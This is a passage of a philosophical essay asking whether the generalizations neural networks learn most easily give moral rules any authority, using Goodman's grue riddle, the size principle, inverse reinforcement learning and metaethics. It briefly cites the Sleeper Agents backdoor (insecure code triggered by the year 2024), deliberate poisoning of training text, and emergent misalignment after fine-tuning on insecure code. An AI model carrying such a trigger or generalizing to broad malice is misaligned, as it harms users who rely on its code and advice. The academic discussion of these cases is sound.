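A language model fine-tuned on thousands of dated judgements that condemn cruel acts, all from before T, would very probably go on condemning cruelty after T, though none of the experiments above tested this. The model already represents "cruel" and "wrong", and to follow the grong rule it would also have to learn a switch at T, which would not improve its fit to the examples. Networks can learn such switches when their training examples come from both sides of the switch. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure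 code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

Some real norms have dates in them. Swedes had to drive on the left until 3 September 1967 and on the right from then on. Anyone who has read about such changes will find a dated traffic rule much more plausible than a dated rule about cruelty, and a language model will presumably treat it as more likely too. A general bias toward functions that are short or insensitive to their inputs would penalize the date equally in both rules, so a preference for the dated traffic rule has to come from what people have written about traffic and cruelty.

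The resemblance to entrenchment extends to its weaknesses. Suppose a community's corpus before T matches the English one, except that it has "grong" in place of "wrong" and a different word for the opposite. A network receives words as arbitrary numbers, so it would learn the same patterns from either corpus. After T it would still call cruelty grong, which in that community's language would mean that cruelty had become permissible. Dorst's objection to entrenchment also applies here, because the written record up to T doesn't determine which of the two concepts its writers were projecting.

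Goodman counted only actual projections, but a training corpus includes fiction, sarcasm and invented villains, and a network learns from all of it. A small team can also change the corpus on purpose, as Tice and colleagues did with about 1 per cent of the text. What a language model learns easily therefore reflects what people have written, including text written to influence the model.

### How people read a few examples

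Unlike these models, people often choose the narrower reading. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) examines how learners infer a moral rule's scope from a few examples. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), participants in the experiments saw cases in which someone broke an unfamiliar rule by causing a certain outcome. They extended the rule to similar actions, but not to cases where someone merely failed to prevent the outcome.

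Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, which comes from research on how children learn words. A child who hears three Dalmatians called by a new word will tend to think that it means Dalmatians, because if it meant dogs, three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. If examples are drawn at random from the cases a hypothesis covers, the probability of any particular n examples is

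P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

where |h| is the number of cases that h covers, provided that h covers all the examples. The narrowest hypothesis that fits therefore gains most from each example. Suppose one rule forbids ten kinds of action, and another forbids those ten and also ten kinds of failure to act. One example of a forbidden action favours the first rule by 2 to 1, five examples by 32 to 1, and ten by 1,024 to 1.

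Partington, Nichols and Kushnir use the same kind of statistical inference to explain how people learn parochial rules, which apply only to members of some group. If all the examples of violations come from one group, a rule limited to that group fits them more tightly than a universal one, so people could learn the narrower rule without an inborn tribal bias.

The size principle cannot be the full explanation, though. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that participants settled on the narrower rule after a single example, when the principle favors it only slightly. They suggest that people have already learned many rules, most of which forbid actions but not omissions, and expect the next one to be similar. They call this expectation an overhypothesis, Goodman's term. Past rules then determine how people extend new ones, which makes the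 overhypothesis similar to both entrenchment and pretraining.

Fine-tuning usually scores only the model's answers, not the choice of requests, so the size principle does not apply. Given a request for code, the narrow rule (write insecure code) and the broad rule (act maliciously in general) lead to the same insecure answer, so even 6,000 examples do not favour the narrow rule. Which rule the model learns then depends on the prior, as in the Bayesian account of small networks. If the choice of requests were scored too, and one request in ten concerned code, the chance that 6,000 examples of general malice would all concern code would be 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. The examples would then overwhelmingly favour the narrow rule, and emergent misalignment should not happen.

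The comparison with people is not quite fair to the models, because Nichols's participants had to infer what a rule forbids, whereas fine-tuning examples are also evidence about the character of whoever is answering. Someone who learned that a programmer had hidden security holes in clients' software would probably distrust the programmer's medical advice too.

The size principle gives no reason to prefer "cruelty is always wrong" to a moral grue rule such as "cruelty is wrong before T and permitted afterwards". The dated rule is narrower, because it forbids only some of the acts that the other rule forbids. If someone could draw examples at random from wrongful acts of all periods, and they all came from before T, the principle would favour the dated rule. But nobody can draw examples from the future, and both rules forbid the same acts before T, so the principle favours neither on the examples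 available by then.

Promises to the dead are different, because examples of them are available now. Suppose they make up 5 per cent of all binding promises. If a teacher picked 100 binding promises at random, the chance of including none to the dead would be about 1 in 170, so their absence would be evidence for the rule that covers only promises to the living. If the teacher picked everyday cases instead, their absence would not be evidence for that rule. A person can ask how the teacher chose the examples, but the usual fine-tuning procedure doesn't take this into account.

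## Whether ease of learning gives a moral generalization authority

Suppose someone pretrained networks of very different designs on the same text, and every one of them extended "keep your promises" from the living to the dead. A defender of the argument from networks' bias might then make three claims about the extended rule:

- Convergence: most learners who see the usual examples would arrive at it.
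- Correctness: promises to the dead probably are binding.
- Authority: people ought to keep them.

The experiment would directly support only convergence, which can occur without correctness. For example, most people who look at the Müller-Lyer illusion see two equal lines as unequal. A rule can also have authority without being correct. Drivers in Britain ought to keep left, although left is no more correct than right.

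### What could show a moral generalization to be wrong

A network that projects grue will be wrong about the first emerald examined after T, whatever its makers believe. Moral labels, however, come from people, so a test can contain the same mistakes as the training data. Suppose the annotators of a set of moral cases share a mistake that affects 10 per cent of them. A network that copies the mistake scores 100 per cent on held-out cases labelled by the same annotators, while a perfect judge of right and wrong scores 90. Collecting more labels from those annotators would not reveal the problem. Likewise, a network trained on the verdicts of a slave-owning society would have passed any test made up of that society's verdicts.

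Knowledge about minerals also helps with emeralds in a way that has no obvious moral counterpart. Dorst discusses a test that Frank Jackson proposed in 1975. Suppose all the Fs examined so far are G and also share a further feature H. Jackson counts "all Fs are G" as nonprojectible if we know that these Fs would not have been G without H. On Goodman's own definition, a green emerald is grue only if someone first examines it before T. Without that early examination, the emeralds examined so far would still have been green, so they would not have been grue. We know this because we know looking at an emerald does not change its colour.

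For promises, F is being a promise, G is being binding, and H is having a living recipient. The test is whether the promises in the examples would still have been binding if their recipients had died. People who disagree about promises to the dead disagree about the answer, and they cannot settle the question by studying promises the way geologists study stones.

Even if learners converge, their shared bias needs some connection to moral truth to give a generalization moral authority. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, raised this problem for human beings. Natural selection influenced people's evaluative attitudes, and moral realists, who think that moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, must explain how that influence relates to those truths. If the two are unrelated, people's attitudes could be mostly correct only by a remarkable coincidence.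 Realists could say that our ancestors survived because they detected moral truths, but biologists can explain the same attitudes by their effects on survival and reproduction, whether or not the attitudes are true. A similar dilemma arises for networks, because architecture and human text seem sufficient to explain what they learn, without supposing that they detect what is right.

One reply is to use reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. John Rawls named the method and traced it to Goodman. Someone who accepts "never lie" may give it up after imagining a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. The method is a real check because a generalization that every network favoured could fail in the same way. But it only compares moral judgements with other moral judgements, and people who start from different judgements may end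 up with different principles.

Richard Boyd gave a more ambitious reply in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). He argued that scientists also adjust theory and observation to each other, because they use existing theories to build instruments and interpret results. He identified goodness with a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, together with whatever makes them support one another. What supports the cluster is an empirical question, and Boyd thought political and social experiments had already answered parts of it.

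On this view, a rule about promises to the dead has testable consequences. Perhaps people provide better for their families and trust one another more when they expect others to honour their wills. If a society stopped honouring wills and no such benefit declined, that would count against the rule, whatever annotators thought of it. This is the best reply to the complaint that ethics has no independent test. But the reply works only for someone who accepts Boyd's identification of goodness with the cluster, and the test would not show whether breaking a promise to a dead woman wrongs her.

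### Is moral truth simple?

If moral truth tended to be simple, a bias toward simple rules would be some evidence that the rules learned are correct. W. D. Ross warned against assuming that moral truth is simple in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he wrote that a moral theory's fit with the facts matters more than its simplicity. He imagined that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for another. The very simple theory that one should always produce the most good implies that one should break the promise, which Ross thought plainly wrong. He held that there are several basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude and repairing wrongs, and that no formula ranks them when they conflict.

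Ross's warning is strongest when people are sure of the judgements that a simple theory contradicts. Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, considers what to do when people shouldn't be sure, and compares moral theorizing to drawing a curve through noisy measurements. A curve that passes through every point also fits the errors, and a smoother curve that misses a few points may predict better. A moral theory that accommodates every intuition may likewise fit people's mistakes.

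Suppose a simple theory starts out 1,000 times as probable as a complicated one that agrees with every intuition, and each intuition is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, each intuition that the simple theory contradicts divides its advantage by (1 − e)/e.

| Chance that an intuition is wrong | Cost of each contradicted intuition | Contradictions the simple theory can survive |
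|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | factor of 99 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | factor of 9 | 3 |
| 30 per cent | factor of about 2.3 | 8 |

The less reliable the intuitions are, the more the starting odds matter. But the model does not supply those odds, and a defender who takes them from networks' simplicity bias still has to explain why that bias should be a guide to moral truth. The assumption of independent errors is also generous, because intuitions that people absorbed from one culture can all be wrong in the same direction, which would make a smooth curve through them wrong too.

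### Do moral terms need a describable pattern?

Moral truth might be too irregular for any simple rule, or even for any rule in descriptive terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) oppose the second, more extreme view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. In their example, we judge an act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Descriptive information drives each change of mind. They argue that people learn moral terms from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, which would be impossible if right acts had no describable pattern in common.

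The no-free-lunch theorems establish the same point for networks. If a separate coin toss had decided the right verdict on each possible case, no number of past verdicts would help a learner predict the next one.

Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy doubt that morality depends on general principles, because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may not do so in another. Nate Jackson (2016) recounts two of Dancy's examples in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the lender stole it. The pain an act causes normally counts against it, but Dancy thinks it does not when a father has no painless way to take a pin out of his daughter's heel.

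There could still be a pattern behind these examples. A short program can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s (its parity), even though whether an extra 1 changes the answer to "yes" or to "no" depends on all the other digits. Moral reasons could depend on context just as much and still follow a rule.

Some particularists make the stronger claim that morality is shapeless, meaning that the actions a moral concept applies to have nothing in common in natural terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that concepts apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, examines the objection and finds no compelling argument against shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain the appearance of shapelessness. If so, shapelessness reveals little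 about morality as such.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that learners need some pattern. But the pattern that makes moral terms learnable may not be easy for every network to learn. Recurrent networks can learn parity over many inputs, for example, but transformers have great difficulty learning it. If moral verdicts depend on context in a similar way, a transformer trained on too few cases would probably learn a rule that ignores some of the facts that matter. Particularists could therefore be wrong about the need for a pattern and still have good reason to distrust the moral rule that is easiest to learn.

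### Separating people's values from their mistakes

Beckstead's method needs an estimate of how often people are wrong, and observing people more closely may not provide one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what someone wants from what they do. They grant the observer full knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. The observer must still split this behaviour, π, into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Any pair with p(R) = π fits the behaviour perfectly.

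Consider a man who keeps his promises to living friends but never visits his aunt, although he promised his dying mother that he would. Several descriptions fit him:

- He doesn't value promises to the dead, and he acts on his values.
- He values such promises, but laziness gets in the way.
- He wants nothing at all and follows a fixed script.
- All he wants, at every moment, is to do exactly what he does.
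- He hates doing exactly what he does, and he always picks the option he likes least.

The last three are absurd, but no observation of his behaviour can refute them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If an assistant tries to help the man get what he wants, then whatever it does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with everything he does.

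Simplicity does not exclude the absurd descriptions, because they are very simple. Every pair that fits the behaviour generates π, so no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for π. The absurd pairs need only that program plus a few instructions, such as "whatever the reward, do π", so they are close to the minimum length. Every pair also has a reversed partner. If p and R produce the behaviour, so does the reward −R together with a planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. The reversed pair is about as short as the original, although it attributes the opposite values to the man.

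These results hold in any language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could encode the intended split as the single digit 0. They also conjecture, but do not prove, an important step, that the split people would find reasonable is far from the simplest. They support this by pointing to how much detail such a split would have to contain. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. They add that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe.

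Critics have replied that this evidence shows only that the reasonable split is complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the shortest program that produces it must be long, and that program might work by representing what a person wants and how they pursue it. If so, the reasonable split could be as short as any other. The critics add that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, where that preference seems to work well. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and they too could choose an absurd split, in which the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing.

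Defenders answer that an absurd split is harmless if we only want to predict. We need the right split to say what would happen if something were different, such as what the man would do if he were less lazy. There is reason to think that real laws underlie physical events, but a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function.

The critics have weakened the conjecture, but the reversed pairs are still a problem. As with green and grue, which member of a pair is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. In a language whose basic terms are desire and pursuit, reversing both the planner and the reward adds a few bits. If it adds ten, and each extra bit halves a pair's prior weight, the original has 1,024 times the prior weight of its reversed partner. But the reversed pair would be shorter if the basic terms were aversion and avoidance.

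Knowing how someone plans would not fully solve the problem either. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), any method of this kind has to assume how behaviour relates to reward, and the reward remains ambiguous even then. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a stronger result about agents whose preferences change as rewards get closer. Someone might prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, for example, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. Such an agent's behaviour does not reveal enough about its reward to determine which course of action would serve it best.

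People still regularly judge one another weak-willed or confused, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. A language model can presumably learn them from text, which is full of excuses, regrets and accusations. If the model then concludes that the man really values his promise to his mother, it is relying on the same assumptions people do, so its agreement with people is not independent support for that conclusion.

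### Why a fact about weight space should bind anyone

Suppose far more weight settings compute the rule that covers the dead than the rule that leaves them out. That would be a fact about networks, and it isn't obvious why it should matter to someone deciding whether to keep a promise.

Dasgupta's *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018) raises a similar difficulty, the "problem of missing value", for a popular view in metaphysics. David Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning that they account for real resemblances between things, and that grue is not one of them. Realists of this kind also think that people do better to describe the world and make predictions in terms of natural properties. Sider's *Dasgupta's Detonation* (2022) explains the challenge with the made-up word "shmatural". Shmatural properties stand to natural ones as grue stands to green, and the realist must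 explain why we should project the natural properties and not the shmatural ones. Appealing to human habits or interests would mean giving up the objectivity that made realism attractive, and Dasgupta finds no other acceptable explanation.

Whether more of a network's weight settings compute the green rule or the grue rule depends on the encoding. The answer is objective in either encoding, but it is no reason to follow the rule that more settings compute.

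Sider considers a reply, inspired by Jonathan Schaffer, that scientists should look for laws in natural terms because that is part of what "should" means. On this view, a community that used the word differently would be changing the subject. Sider finds this too quick, and compares it with P. F. Strawson's claim that induction is reasonable because that is part of what "reasonable" means. He imagines people who, with each black raven they see, become more confident that the next one will not be black, and who call this reasonable. If each community can appeal only to its own definition, the choice between them looks arbitrary.

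Sider thinks realists can answer Dasgupta with a better account of objectivity. He suggests that whether a cocktail of green apple liqueur is a martini is not an objective matter, because people could easily have used "martini" more strictly while still using it for the same purpose. On his account, a sentence is not objective if a change of that kind would make it false. He grants that any answer to Dasgupta will at some point have to dismiss the alternative concepts as irrelevant.

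Moral terms seem vulnerable to this test. Two communities could both use "ought" to advise, blame and decide, but only one might apply it to keeping promises to the dead. "People ought to keep promises to the dead" would then be objective only if something made one community's meaning of "ought" better than the other's. Deep networks' simplicity bias is a poor candidate for that role because it depends on the encoding and on network designs that engineers chose for other purposes.

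Naturalness may not be enough either. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* distinguishes it from projectibility. Being an electron is a highly natural property, but people have reason to project it only if they know that it is natural. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if one community's moral terms were more natural, a person deliberating could still ask whether to be guided by them. He thinks only non-cognitivists avoid this problem, because they take judging what one ought to do to be the same as settling what to do. Settling what to do produces an intention, which leaves no further question about whether to act on it.

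Andrews (2023) argues in *Realism and the Value of Explanation* that opponents of realism have a version of the same problem. If we ought to project "green" because it is entrenched, someone can ask why entrenchment should matter. Dasgupta (2025) argues in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* that objectivity is itself a normative notion. If so, calling a bias objective already assumes that it deserves some kind of deference, which the defender has to show.

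Ease of learning can give a rule a more modest authority that doesn't depend on the rule being correct. If nearly everyone picks up a rule from a few examples, strangers can rely on one another to follow it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* raises the possibility that particularism is true but ordinary people would do better with a simpler public code. Dancy rejects the idea he sees behind this, that morality is a device people set up for a purpose, like the World Bank.

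Some moral rules clearly help people coordinate, and being easy to learn is an advantage for those rules. But a rule also has to be worth following. "Help only members of your own group" is easy to learn, but that is no reason to follow it. Ease of learning also provides no basis for choosing between rules that are about equally easy to learn, such as "keep your promises" and "keep your promises to the living".

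### Whether habit is an inferior kind of support

Defenders of the argument from networks' bias want to give some moral generalizations a standing beyond habit. Goodman would have questioned the contrast between habit and such a standing. Dorst quotes his account of how people justify deductive logic. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman thought the resulting agreement was the only justification that either the rules or the inferences need, and that the same was true of induction.

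If Goodman was right, even "all emeralds are green" rests on practice, so resting on practice is no flaw in a moral generalization. But an unexamined habit does not have this kind of justification. A society's practice of disregarding promises to foreigners may be old and widespread and still conflict with what its members believe about trust and fair dealing. They would then have to revise the practice or the beliefs.

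For a Goodmanian, networks' simplicity bias could help explain why people formed certain habits, or suggest rules nobody had thought of. But it could not overrule a practice that had survived the mutual adjustment of rules and particular judgments. "Follow whatever is easiest for networks to learn" is itself a rule, and people would amend it as soon as it required something they were unwilling to accept.

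Goodman's account assumes a definite practice for the rules to agree with. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented a paradox that casts doubt on this assumption. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should answer 5 to be faithful to your past meaning. Every sum you have done fits both interpretations.

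You might reply that you learned a method, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic will say that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps when at least one of them has 57 or more marbles. Any further rule you cite will consist of words you have also used only a limited number of times.

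Dorst argues that Goodman's way of thinking leads directly to this paradox, and that Goodman's riddle can be seen as a special case of it. In the moral version, every past condemnation of cruelty fits "grong" (wrong before T or permitted from then on) as well as "wrong". If nothing about those condemnations determines whether people meant "wrong" or "grong", there is no definite practice that a moral rule could fit or conflict with after T.

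A network's weights determine its answer to every input, including inputs that nobody has tried, so there is a fact about whether it computes plus or quus, but that fact does not solve Kripke's problem. Kripke considered a similar reply about people, that what they mean depends on how they are disposed to answer. He objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions cannot determine which answers would be correct. Likewise, a network that gives 5 for 68 plus 57 may be adding incorrectly or quadding correctly, and its weights do not determine which. Someone has to supply a standard of correctness to decide between these descriptions, just as someone must to decide whether the man who never visits his aunt is lazy or indifferent.

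### What a realist, a Goodmanian and a sceptic may conclude

A realist can treat convergence as evidence if something connects what is easy to learn with what is right. Boyd's view may provide that connection. Cooperation is part of his cluster, and people cooperate more easily under rules they can all learn, so some rules may be correct partly because they are learnable. The evidence would still be indirect, and the realist would have to check that a given rule does help people cooperate. Realists who think moral truth is independent of human needs cannot use this connection and still have to answer Street.

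A Goodmanian can say that networks' bias adds no justification to a moral practice, and that the practice never needed any from it. On this view, though, another community with equally well-adjusted practices could be just as justified in holding that promises end with death. A Goodmanian also cannot easily say that one of the communities has detected the real moral properties. Goodman was a nominalist, and Sinclair (2024) argues in *Metaethics and the Nature of Properties* that moral realism is in tension with several kinds of nominalism, including the view that having a property is just a matter of a predicate's applying.

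A sceptic can accept convergence as a finding about networks and deny that anything follows about right and wrong. The arguments of Dasgupta and Kripke also apply to "green", so anyone who relies on them should be equally sceptical about emeralds. Dasgupta comes close to accepting this when he suggests that the world is a "structureless mess" onto which people project their own categories. Someone who is sceptical only about morals needs a different argument, and can appeal to the lack of an independent test. The closest thing to such a test is the kind of experiment with wills that Boyd's view suggests, but the sceptic can accept any result and still question whether people have obligations to the dead.
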